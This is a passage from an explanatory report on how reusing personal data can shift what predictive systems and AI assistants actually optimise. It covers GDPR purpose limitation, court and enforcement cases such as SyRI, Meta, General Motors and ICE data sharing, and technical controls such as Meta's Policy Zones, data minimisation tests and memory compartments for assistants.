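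noyb's prediction that companies could use personal data with almost no limits may be too strong. The GDPR requires an organisation to have a legal basis *and* a compatible purpose, so making legitimate interest easier to claim would not automatically abolish the compatibility test. How much of the test survived would depend on the final wording and on how courts interpreted it. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that can lawfully use old data for AI has less reason to ask whether the new purpose fits the old one.

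If the changes pass, more systems will probably receive outside data, which would create more opportunities for both useful reuse and objective creep. The published summaries of the Council's position include no requirement for a company to check whether the added data has changed whom its system selects.

### Broad purposes and the effective objective

Purpose limitation depends on how an organisation words its purpose. Biega's examples from Google's privacy policy include "Provide our services" and "Develop new services". Almost any use of data fits such a description, so a compatibility test has little to compare. If the clinic says its purpose is "to manage appointments", its model fits that purpose equally well before and after the credit data arrive.

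More precise wording would help. If the clinic's purpose were "to telephone patients who will attend only if somebody calls", an assessor could see that the credit data made it worse at this. But a purpose can be so narrow that no reuse is compatible, or so technical that patients cannot understand what they are agreeing to. Biega suggests writing each purpose in two versions, a plain one for the public and a more technical one for the people who assess compatibility.

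Even with a precise purpose, an organisation can keep data it does not need if it measures the wrong thing. The GDPR has a separate principle of *data minimisation*, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Researchers, including Biega, have proposed applying it by measuring how well a system performs with less data. If the clinic removed the credit data, its list would include fewer patients who would miss a visit without a call (40 instead of 50), so a test that counted those patients would favour keeping the data. But the clinic would save more visits (19 instead of 10), so a test that counted visits saved would favour deleting the data.

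The same problem could arise under the AI Act. If a regulator investigates possible social scoring, the European Commission expects the organisation to show that it used only related data and that the system is "performing as intended". The clinic could respond with its improved prediction scores. Unless somebody had counted the visits saved by the calls, the regulator would not learn that the number had fallen.

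## Court rulings and enforcement

Courts and regulators have stopped several organisations from reusing data. They usually decided whether the organisation was allowed to have or combine the data, and only occasionally looked at whom its system selected.

### The Dutch SyRI judgment

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a system the Dutch government used to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Councils, benefit agencies, the tax authority, the immigration service and labour inspectors could pool their records for a project, usually in one neighbourhood. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including records of work, housing, property, taxes and fines. An earlier Dutch project, Waterproof, used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities.

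The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) ended the use of SyRI. According to the judgment, a risk model gave a person points for each warning sign in the linked records. If the total passed a threshold, analysts at the labour inspectorate decided whether to report the person to the participating bodies. A report could stay on a register for two years, and no law required anyone to tell the person.

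The government told the court that a warning sign earned more points the rarer it was. An arrangement found at one address in 1,000 would score higher than one found at one address in ten, even if the people living there were no more likely to be cheating. SyRI could therefore have selected unusual households as well as dishonest ones. Rarity was not the only influence on the points, and the government said its warning signs had worked in practice.

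The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The court said it had no objective information to check this, because the government had kept the model secret so that people could not adjust their behaviour to avoid detection.

#### Transparency and proportionality

The judges applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life for a legitimate aim, but it must strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. The court accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion. The campaign groups that sued argued that SyRI's projects had produced nothing, but the court held that the government did not have to show in advance that the system worked.

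The court ruled that the SyRI law did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. The law did not specify which facts counted as warning signs, how the model worked or how it had been validated, so people could hardly contest a report about them. This secrecy also made it impossible to check for discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court saw a risk that the system would inadvertently make links based on poverty or an immigrant background. Analysts reviewed each case, but this did not remove the risk because their method was also secret.

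The court found the stated purpose specific enough for purpose limitation, but objected to how much data the law allowed for that purpose, since it was "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not use. Each body decided whether its own records were necessary, and nobody independent reviewed the combination. This matters for objective creep because a dataset that looks harmless by itself can change whom a model selects when combined with others.

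#### After SyRI

The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. It left in place a broader provision that lets the same bodies exchange data, and refused to order the government to disclose the risk models or destroy all the data. Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, says that the government did not appeal and that Rotterdam and other cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

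No single system replaced SyRI. Amsterdam built its own much smaller model, Smart Check. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law on data processing by partnerships, which critics call "Super SyRI". The law gives four named partnerships of public bodies, mostly concerned with crime, a legal basis for pooling data.

The court wanted to know what SyRI's scores responded to, which is close to asking what its effective objective was. It never found out, and its ruling did not require the government to tell anyone else. SyRI clearly used outside data, but the judgment does not show whether those data improved the system's results or shifted its choices. The case is therefore weak evidence of objective creep, though it strongly supports the claim that secrecy can stop a court from testing for it.

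### Meta's combined data

Meta combined data about people's activity on Facebook with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps that used its tools, in order to sell advertising. In 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, told Meta to stop making this data combination a condition of using Facebook in Germany. Meta challenged the decision, and a German court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the EU.

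In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that a competition authority can consider breaches of the GDPR when it decides whether a company has abused its market power. It then rejected most of Meta's reasons for combining the data without consent:

- Personalised content might be useful to users, but Meta would have to show that it could not provide the service without it.
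- Meta's interest in funding a free service did not override users' interest in keeping their data out of personalised advertising.
- The Court doubted that improving the product could justify such extensive use of data either.

That left consent, which the Court said a dominant company can validly obtain, provided users can refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the whole service. The company may offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

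In November 2023 Meta began asking European users either to accept personalised advertising or to pay a monthly subscription. It also introduced settings that let people keep their Facebook and Instagram data separate, and the Bundeskartellamt closed its case in October 2024. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms, because Meta had not offered users who did not pay an equivalent service that used less of their data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would let EU users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for more limited personalisation.

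In *Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-446/21, 2024), the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems objected to receiving advertisements that seemed to be based on his sexual orientation. The Court ruled that data minimisation forbids a social network from targeting advertisements with all the personal data it holds, without any time limit or distinction between types of data. It also ruled that Schrems's mention of his orientation at a public event did not entitle Meta to use other data about it from outside websites and apps. Late in 2025 the Austrian Supreme Court applied the ruling and ordered Meta to give Schrems full access to his data and to stop using data from outside sites to personalise his advertising without consent.

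These rulings changed the choices Meta offers, but they did not examine what its advertising system favours. Suppose outside data let the system recognise compulsive gamblers, and it showed them more betting advertisements because they click on them. A gambler who agreed to share everything would still receive those advertisements. The limits on time and type of data might reduce the problem if Meta has to drop the data that reveal a gambling habit. That depends on which data Meta and the national courts consider necessary for advertising. If they judge necessity by clicks, the gambling data will look very useful.

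### Driving records sold to insurers

Insurers received records of how people drove their General Motors cars, without the drivers' knowledge. Unlike the credit histories some insurers use to set prices, these records were about driving. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that General Motors used a misleading process to enrol people in its OnStar connected car service and its Smart Driver feature, then collected and sold precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles. The buyers included consumer reporting agencies used by insurers, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

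The FTC's order, finalised in January 2026, bans General Motors from giving these data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. *Caught secretly selling car owners' driving data* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that the ban applies even if a customer consents. For 20 years, the company must also get express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from its connected vehicles, with exceptions such as emergencies. Owners can request a copy of their data and its deletion.

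These data quite possibly served the stated goal of insurance better than credit scores do, at least if the goal is to charge people according to how they drive. The European Commission's guidelines on social scoring likewise treat recorded speeding as relevant. However, the FTC objected to how General Motors had obtained and sold the data, not to their relevance.

Driving data can also be misleading. A driver who brakes hard several times a day may be careless, or may commute through a city where other drivers cut in. An insurer could test this by comparing claims from drivers with similar braking records on different kinds of road. The order binds General Motors and OnStar, not insurers, so it does not require an insurer to run such a test, recalculate a premium, or retrain a pricing model already trained on the data.

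### Orders to delete models

The FTC has sometimes dealt with that last problem by ordering a company to delete the model as well as the data. An early example is its 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum used customers' photographs to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to businesses, and that it kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete those people's photographs, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without express consent, and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs or videos.

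A trained model keeps patterns it learned from data after the data are deleted, so deleting only the photographs would have left the company with most of what it gained by misusing them. Deleting the model as well removes that benefit, which a company might otherwise keep by treating a fine as a business expense. By the time of the order, however, the company had closed the app and was continuing its facial recognition business under the name Paravision. It was free to train new models on photographs it had obtained lawfully.

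The clinic could likewise replace a deleted model with one trained on its own billing records and get much the same list. An order to delete a model penalises the use of the wrong data but does not change the label or the measured objective.

The FTC looked more closely at a system's results in its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to alert staff to suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, that alerts were more likely to be wrong in neighbourhoods with many Black or Asian residents, and that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on the technology and had to delete the images and the models developed from them. The FTC could consider false matches because American law forbids business practices that cause people unfair and substantial harm, which makes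 a system's results relevant as well as its data. Of the cases here, this one came closest to examining the effective objective, but it did not establish that adding data had changed whom the system selected.

### Tax and health records for immigration enforcement

In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports people, began asking other agencies for records collected for very different purposes. It requested addresses from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, and personal details from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The lawsuits over these two requests started from almost opposite legal rules.

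| | Tax records | Medicaid records |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set by Congress | The IRS must keep them confidential unless the requesting agency meets strict conditions | Agencies must tell immigration officials the identity and location of noncitizens on request |
| What courts have said ICE may receive | Addresses, after a valid request in a criminal investigation | Basic details of people who are not lawfully in the country |
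| Latest ruling | 8 September 2026: an appeals court kept the block on the IRS's procedure | 3 September 2026: a judge barred ICE from data on people with valid visas |

#### Two rulings on tax addresses

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, has ruled on the tax records twice. One lawsuit began shortly after newspapers reported in early 2025 that ICE was seeking addresses (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The groups that sued argued that the tax code did not let the IRS disclose an address alone. In February 2026 the court ruled against them, holding that the IRS may do so "upon a valid request", according to Notice & Comment's *D. C. Circuit Review*.

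The other lawsuit concerned whether the requests were valid. ICE asked for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people, and the IRS sent 47,289 records, or about 3.7%. The law required ICE to supply an address for each person first. Raymond (2026) reported in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postal code. A lower court blocked the practice in November 2025, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the block in September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard criticised the IRS for automating the review of millions of records without looking at any individually.

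The address requirement limits what tax records can be used for. If ICE has to provide a real address, the IRS can do little more than confirm or update what ICE already knows about a particular person. Without that requirement, ICE can use tax records to find people in bulk. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*, the IRS admitted that for fewer than 5% of the people it had matched, it mistakenly filled in address details that ICE did not have. That could be as many as 2,300 people.

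In February 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts also blocked the sharing of tax addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal*. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reported that judges of the First Circuit, the regional appeals court, suggested at a later hearing that the government's reading of the law could expose almost anyone's tax records.

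#### Medicaid

Twenty states sued over the Medicaid data in July 2025, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily stopped the sharing. He required the agencies to explain why they had abandoned their policy of not using Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. After they submitted explanations, his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed ICE to receive six details about people who were not lawfully in the country: citizenship, immigration status, address, telephone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. It barred the sharing of any other data from the 22 states by then involved.

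Chhabria thought the law on addresses was clear and described the agencies' explanations as "hardly masterpieces" but good enough. He was stricter about other data because the agencies had not explained which data they wanted or why they needed it for immigration enforcement. He found it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for ICE to have sensitive medical information.

The agencies then broke the limits. In January 2026 health officials sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reported that ICE passed it to Palantir, whose software shows agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. Officials later sent the same dataset to ICE a second time by mistake, and a search in July found that half a dozen users still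 had copies of the original. ICE said it had deleted the copies it found but could not be sure it had found every version. Palantir said the data had been purged.

In September Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have data on immigrants with valid visas. According to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*, in Becker's, he was also sceptical about giving ICE data on people with other temporary permission to stay, and told the two sides to agree on how to protect them.

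Other courts have been more willing to let agencies share data. A New York judge refused to block a plan to share aid recipients' information with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*). The Supreme Court let the department restore an upgraded database for checking citizenship before the 2026 midterm elections (Law360, *Supreme Court Revives DHS Voter Citizenship Database*).

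#### What the American courts examined

The American judges asked what Congress had allowed and whether the agencies had followed the rules, so ICE could get an address from a health programme more easily than from a tax return. None of these rulings depended on how closely immigration enforcement is related to taxation or health care. An assessor using the GDPR's compatibility factors would probably have found both links weak.

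American administrative law requires an agency that changes its policy to acknowledge the change and give reasons. In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) faulted the IRS for failing to acknowledge and explain its departure from strict confidentiality. The court's criticism is close to Koops's complaint that function creep goes unacknowledged, and the requirement makes it harder for an agency to drift into a new use of data without deciding on it. But the requirement applies to the policy of sharing data, and would not necessarily call for an explanation if the shared data then changed whom ICE arrested.

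Such a change is plausible. Homeland Security told Reuters that it wants to find and remove people with final deportation orders. Tax and Medicaid records are most useful for finding people who file returns, enrol in public programmes and keep their addresses up to date. Arrests could therefore shift towards people with settled lives and away from those who avoid official records, some of whom may be a higher priority. Testing this would require comparing arrests that relied on the shared records with arrests that did not. The courts had no reason to ask for this, since the result would not have affected whether the sharing was legal. Without that comparison, these cases show function creep much more clearly than objective creep.

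### When parliament changes the purpose

Denmark's student-aid agency consulted its regulator before building a tool to check whether new applications for a disability supplement included enough supporting documents. The supplement is for students whose permanent disabilities severely limit their ability to work. The agency planned to train the tool on about 3,000 old applications. According to Rijo (2026), in *Danish watchdog rejects web notice for AI*, the data would include applicants' health, income, education, employment and social circumstances.

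In June 2024 the Danish data protection authority said that existing student-aid law permitted training the tool, but that the agency would have to write to the former applicants individually because a notice on its website would not be enough. It said that running the tool on new applications would need "a relatively clear supplementary national legal basis". In June 2025 parliament passed a law to provide one.

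There is a good argument for putting the new purpose to a vote in parliament. Applicants had supplied medical records to get a grant, not to train software, and a vote lets the public see and dispute the change. They would have had no such chance if an agency had quietly decided that the two purposes were compatible. But a government that wants to reuse data can often get the law changed, in which case purpose limitation makes it announce the reuse but may not prevent it.

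A statute does not always make a system lawful, either. SyRI had a legal basis from 2014, but the Hague court set it aside because the law lacked adequate safeguards. A Danish law that set clear limits on data and provided a way to contest the tool's results would be easier to defend than one that merely authorised the tool.

Even a well-written law cannot guarantee that the tool checks documents. Suppose staff had often asked applicants with psychiatric conditions for more evidence, whatever they had already sent. A model trained on those cases could learn to flag the condition instead of the missing paperwork, and the applicants' health and employment records would help it do so. Flagged applications would go to a member of staff, so the likely harm is a delay and another request for documents, not an automatic refusal. The agency could check for this by having experienced staff assess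 a sample of applications without seeing the tool's results.

In its reported answers, the regulator addressed the legal basis and the notice to applicants, but not what the model would learn. On the available evidence, this is not a case of objective creep, because most of the data came from applications for the same supplement and nobody has shown that the tool's choices departed from its goal. Parliament's decision also made the change of purpose open.

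### Reuse that leaves no case

Each of these disputes began because somebody outside the organisation knew about the data, or because the organisation asked for advice. News reports prompted the lawsuit over tax addresses. Consumer complaints, press coverage and private lawsuits came before the FTC's action against General Motors. The SyRI law required the government to announce each project in its official gazette, so campaigners at least knew the system existed.

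A company that merges two of its own databases may leave no such trace. The clinic's patients could discover, perhaps from the broker, that it had bought their credit records, but they would be unlikely to notice that it had started using its own billing records to decide whom to call. Enforcement cases therefore probably over-represent large companies, transfers between organisations, and government programmes that need a public legal basis. They cannot show how common reuse is, and a country with few cases may have careful organisations or an inactive regulator.

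Objective creep is even less likely to lead to a case, because it can happen when an organisation uses data lawfully. If the clinic's patients had all consented to the use of their credit records, a regulator might have no breach to pursue, and the patients who no longer received a call would not know they had lost anything.

The existing cases can also leave the facts unsettled. The FTC's orders against General Motors and Everalbum were settlements, so no court tested the allegations at trial. The American rulings on Medicaid data were preliminary and came before a full hearing of the evidence.

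A regulator could learn more by inspecting organisations at random. It could ask each organisation which datasets its system had gained since launch, then require it to score the same people with and without those datasets. This would also find cases where the outside data had helped, which nobody has a reason to take to court. The regulator would need the legal power to demand the test, staff who could judge the results and a way to measure the system's stated goal.

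## Tests of technical controls

Inspectors can detect objective creep by comparing a system's decisions with and without its outside data, but only after it has happened. Technical controls act earlier, by keeping data out of a system or restricting how it uses them. To prevent objective creep altogether, these controls would have to cover all three ways outside data enter a system: people add datasets, software searches data lakes for useful columns, and agents or assistants pick up facts as they work.

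### Controls on data stores

For each request, an ordinary access control system checks who is asking, which table they want, and whether they want to read or change it. Once it grants access, it doesn't check how the data is used. Someone at the clinic with permission to read billing records for invoicing could therefore also train an attendance model on them.

*Purpose-based access control* also checks why data is being requested. Each table has a list of permitted purposes, each request states a purpose, and the system refuses any request whose purpose is not on the list. This can stop an automated search from joining tables that nobody has approved for the task, but only if the stated purpose is true. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025) points out that one early system for businesses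 let the requesting application validate its own purpose.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues' own design combines software that holds general GDPR rules with a privacy expert who answers questions about the case, such as which legal basis applies. The software then either builds a legal argument for granting access or shows that the argument fails. The expert's answers expire, so they must be reconsidered periodically. The team assessed the design against requirements drawn from the GDPR, which tests its legal reasoning but not its effect on decisions. An expert could still approve the clinic's billing records, for the same reasons that a careful GDPR assessor might.

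#### Meta's Policy Zones

Access rules apply to a table, but people copy, join and summarise tables. *Information-flow control* attaches the restriction to the data itself, so that it also applies to anything people make from the data. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has built a very large system of this kind called Policy Zones.

Meta (2024) explains the Policy Zones system with an invented rule that banana data may be used for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. Engineers put a label on the banana data. When a program reads the data, Policy Zones checks where the program's output will go. If the destination has no banana label, the engineers can add one, block the flow, or record that no banana data reach the destination. At first the system only logs violations. Once the engineers have dealt with those, it blocks new ones automatically.

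Engineers also have to find out where the data already go. In a 2025 post, Meta gives the example of tracing the religion that people enter in Facebook Dating as it moves from one system to the next (Meta, 2025).

The labels also apply to AI models. In a post about its data warehouse, Meta (2025) describes a spam filter trained on facts about messages, such as delivery times, but not on their content. A training job that reads messaging data inherits the messaging label, and so does the model it produces. Each model also has a declared business purpose, which the system compares with the purposes the label allows.

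Policy Zones checks tens of millions of data flows a day, but Meta acknowledges some gaps. The system has trouble tracing programs written in general-purpose languages, so Meta still keeps some data in separate stores. Labels can also spread too far, because everything derived from restricted data inherits the restriction, even if nothing sensitive remains in it. Engineers can therefore remove a label under set rules, which may include review by human experts. These exceptions make the system usable, but a mistaken approval could let restricted data out.

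Policy Zones was also difficult to build. Meta says that applying one complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. In the talk *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Marsala (2025) describes three early approaches that the company had to redesign: passing policies automatically from service to service, using a single policy for every requirement, and running all the checks at one central point.

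#### The leaked document

In April 2022, Motherboard reported on an internal document by Facebook's advertising engineers (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2022, *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data*). Information Age's *Facebook has lost control of your data* dates the document to 2021. The engineers compared the company's mixture of user data to a bottle of ink. They wrote that Facebook had built systems "with open borders" and lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how those systems used data, so it could not confidently promise regulators that it would not use particular data for a particular purpose. A Facebook spokesperson replied that the document did not show the company was breaking the law, because it left out Facebook's extensive existing controls (TechRadar, *Facebook doesn't really know where all your data goes, leak suggests*).

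The document and Meta's later posts describe the same original problem. In 2024 Meta wrote that its older controls "did not scale" once the rules on data use affected dozens of systems, which is close to its engineers' earlier complaint. Both accounts may also be accurate for the periods they describe, since Meta could have fixed much of the problem after 2021.

It is hard to tell how much Meta's technical controls have fixed, because the published figures come from Meta and mostly count checks rather than mistakes. Meta reports trillions of consent checks an hour, but a system could perform that many and still miss an important data flow. An outside auditor could learn more by planting invented records under a restricted label, then searching for traces of them in datasets and models where they should not be.

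If it works as described, Policy Zones is well suited to blocking automated searches, because a search can use only tables whose labels allow its purpose. For a purchased dataset, the protection depends on the label somebody chooses when the data arrive. An agent that reads from labelled stores would face the same restrictions as any other program, but a fact a user types into a chat has no restriction until somebody labels it. Data from any of these sources can still cause objective creep if their permitted purpose is broad enough to cover the task.

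### Controls on predictive models

#### Approved inputs

A simpler control is a list of approved variables. A person reviews each variable, and the training software rejects any that aren't on the list. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) classes this as *breadth-based* data minimisation, which means limiting a model's inputs or making them coarser, for instance by replacing an exact age with an age band.

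Such a list can block both purchased datasets and automated searches, because a new column has no effect until somebody approves it. It also records who approved each variable, which would help with the fourth part of the test for objective creep. It is less useful for an agent, which may read different documents for every task.

The weak point of this control is the reviewer's judgment. *Only Whats Necessary* notes that machine learning software usually has no direct way to verify that an input is relevant or necessary. The hospital's reviewer might think postcodes, home ownership and job status are each harmless, but together they can be used to reconstruct most of the deleted data on access to care. Amsterdam's Smart Check was in effect a field test of a short list, with only 15 inputs, and its errors still shifted from one group of applicants to another between the tests and the live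 pilot.

#### Accuracy with less data

Researchers can test what data is necessary by removing some and measuring how much worse the system gets, rather than by asking a reviewer. Biega, Potash and colleagues did this with film recommendations in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020). They used about 170,000 ratings by 2,500 people, each of whom had rated at least 45 films. For 30% of these people, they hid most of the ratings and used two standard methods to predict some others. The *nearest-neighbour* method predicts a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. *Matrix factorisation* learns a short list of numbers for each person and each film, then predicts ratings from how well the two lists match.

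The table shows the typical error, in stars, when the researchers chose at random which ratings to keep. Ratings range from half a star to five stars.

| Ratings available per person | Share of data withheld | Error, nearest neighbour | Error, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |

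Withholding 99% of a person's ratings increased the error of matrix factorisation by only about 0.06 stars. The increase was small partly because about 61% of all ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4 stars, so even crude guesses are rarely far off. Both methods had also learned from the complete ratings of the other 70% of people. A service that withheld data about everyone would probably lose more accuracy.

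Some individuals had large losses that the averages did not show. Biega and colleagues tried to predict who would lose most from facts such as how many films a person had rated and how popular those films were. For the nearest-neighbour method, these facts explained at most about a tenth of the variation in losses. A company could therefore meet a target for average accuracy while giving some people much worse recommendations, without knowing in advance who they would be.

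Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, looked for the smallest part of each person's viewing or listening history that would keep the quality of that person's recommendations above a chosen level. EASE, a strong recommendation method, needed between 49% and 67% of the data to keep 98% of the quality, depending on the dataset, and about 98% of the data to keep all of it. A simpler method needed as little as 16% of the data to keep 98% of the quality.

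Leysen and colleagues conclude that technical choices, such as the target and the measure of quality, effectively define which data are "necessary". For example, they decided which parts of a person's history to keep by using the system's recommendations from the full history as an estimate of what that person would like. The results held up when checked against films and songs that people had actually chosen. But if outside data had already shifted a system's recommendations, a procedure like this would search for the smallest dataset that preserved the shift.

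The hospital's cost model shows how badly such a test can go wrong. Suppose the hospital has to give up either its clinical data or its access data and wants to keep as much accuracy as it can. The clinical data alone give an R² of 0.25 for cost, while the access data alone give 0.50. If the hospital followed the test, it would therefore delete the clinical data and be left with a score that has no correlation with need.

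Minimisation tests can still reveal data purchases that add nothing, whether the data came from a person or an automated search. But they offer less privacy than their name suggests. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024) found that attackers could still identify people in minimised datasets or reconstruct some of the missing data.

#### Finding proxies inside a model

Anupam Datta, the collaborator who urged Nissenbaum to consider how people use data as well as how data flow, has also worked on detecting how a model uses data. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) treats a trained model as a program made of smaller calculations. The method searches for a calculation whose result is closely associated with a protected fact and also affects the model's decision. Both conditions must hold, so it would not flag a column that correlates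 with race but never changes a decision.

The method identifies which part of the model is responsible for the proxy use, and a person then judges whether that use is acceptable. If it is not, the software removes the proxy from the model while trying to preserve the model's accuracy. In tests on several social datasets, Datta and colleagues found proxies that would have been hard to detect with existing techniques, and removed them while keeping acceptable accuracy.

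At the hospital, the method might show that the model adds up home ownership, job status and postcode in a way that closely tracks access to care. A reviewer could then see that the model was favouring people who already get care easily, even though access was not one of its inputs. The method would work however the data arrived, because it examines the finished model.

However, the hospital would need to suspect that access was a factor, and to have data on it for at least some patients. The clinic's staff might test their model for proxies for race and sex without thinking to check for a shortage of money. Deciding what is acceptable can also be difficult. If the hospital's model includes past spending, removing every proxy for access could make the model worse at identifying need.

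#### What a model keeps

Large neural networks are harder to take apart in this way, and they often contain information nobody intended them to learn. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its *internal representation*, before producing an answer. Song and Shmatikov (2019) call the unintended learning *overlearning* in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained networks on simple tasks, then trained a second model to predict other facts from the internal representation alone. They also tried *censoring*, or training the network to remove a particular fact from its representation. The last column shows the result for whichever of two censoring methods removed more.

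| What the network learned to predict | Unrelated fact | Accuracy of guessing | Accuracy from the representation | Accuracy after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a photograph | Race | 43% | 62% | 53% |
| Gender, from photographs of 500 people | Which person it was | 1% | 34% | 11% |
| Whether a patient's estimated mortality risk was above the lowest level | Age group | 16% | 33% | 27% |
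| Age, from a tweet | Who wrote it | 7% | 38% | 34% |
| Indoors or outdoors, from a photograph | Exact type of scene | 1% | 31% | 2% |

The unrelated facts had little statistical connection with the labels, so the networks were not simply learning them as substitutes. When the researchers showed faces of four races to networks trained to recognise gender from faces of only one race, they could still infer race from the networks about 61% to 62% of the time. Censoring worked well for the photographs of scenes but badly for tweets, where accuracy on the main task fell from 76% to 58% and the researchers could still identify many of the writers from the representation. They could also undo some of the censoring, which raised their success at identifying the person in the photographs of 500 people from 11% to 16%.

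Song and Shmatikov showed that someone can use a small new dataset to adapt a trained network to a new, more intrusive task, even after its owner has erased the original training data. The FTC's orders to delete models as well as data therefore also guard against this kind of reuse.

Overlearning is weaker evidence about how a model makes decisions, because a network can contain information about race without using it to predict gender. Whether the information influences decisions is a separate question, closer to the one Datta and colleagues studied.

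A list of approved inputs can also miss data that reaches a system through another model. Instead of buying credit files, the clinic could buy a model that someone else had trained on them and use its output as a single input called "reliability". No credit column would appear on the list. Meta's method of passing labels from data to models handles this within one company, provided the labels are right, but the buyer of an outside model would have to ask the seller what data it was trained on.

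### Controls on assistants

#### Grouping memories by subject

Assistants usually receive their memories as one long list. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, published in August 2026, grouped them by subject instead. Another language model assigned each memory to one of eleven subjects, such as health, employment or finance, and the assistant received the same memories under those headings. A more flexible version could add new headings, such as "family", when none of the eleven fitted. A third version divided each subject into smaller topics, but reduced leakage less than the other two.

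The paper tested seven models on PersistBench, which measures how often irrelevant memories influence an answer and how often a model fails to use relevant ones. The models included Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), GPT-OSS with 120 billion, Qwen3 with 235 billion, and proprietary models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also tried retrieval, which shows the model only the memories that closely resemble the question.

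| How the model received memories | Average leakage failures | Average failures to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Eleven fixed headings | 5.7 points lower | 24.4% |
| Flexible headings | 8.8 points lower | 20.7% |
| Only memories resembling the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Flexible headings reduced leakage in every model without making the assistants less useful. The largest drop was in DeepSeek V3.2, from 69% to 55%. Most of the leakage remained because headings only guide the model's choice of memories, and it can still read all of them. Retrieval removed memories from the prompt and cut leakage by more than half, but it also discarded many that would have helped. For example, it can miss the memory that a user uses a wheelchair when they ask about a holiday, because the question may look nothing like the memory.

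Headings worked best when both the memory and the question clearly belonged to one subject. They made almost no difference to sycophancy, where the failure rate stayed at around 95%. The benchmark gives each model no more than about 16 memories on average. A real assistant may accumulate hundreds, which could make them harder to sort correctly.

#### Keeping memories out of the prompt

A stricter approach is to decide which memories a model may see before showing it any. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule based on who was present. The system stores each fact with a list of the people who took part in the conversation where it came up. It adds the fact to a later prompt only if everyone in the new conversation was also in the old one. If it can't tell who is present, it uses only public facts.

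In 79 invented scenarios, including attempts to pry and to plant false memories, no forbidden fact entered a prompt. Liu says this follows from the rule itself, since a model cannot repeat what it never received. The test mainly shows that the software applied the rule correctly. A drawback of the rule is that when two people talk to the assistant together, it withholds a fact that each of them knows separately.

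Liu's rule would stop an assistant from telling a landlord about a suspended nursing licence that the user had mentioned in private. It would not stop information from one domain from affecting the user's own answers in another. For example, a user's debts could still affect the medical advice they receive alone, because the user was present in both conversations and the rule therefore allows everything through.

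Some products instead keep memories about different subjects separate. Liu lists several tools for building assistants, including LangChain, Mem0, Zep and Letta, that can store separate memories for different users, agents, sessions or *namespaces* (named compartments). A developer could use one namespace for health and another for a work project. If the software searches only the project's namespace, a health fact stored elsewhere cannot affect the answer, even when it would help.

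Liu did not run these products. The paper's comparison was with an idealised system without restrictions, so it gives no evidence about how well the compartments keep information separate. An outsider could test a compartment without seeing any code. They would tell the assistant an invented health fact in the health compartment, then ask the same questions in another compartment with and without that fact stored. Searching the answers for the fact would not be enough, because private information can change an answer that never mentions it.

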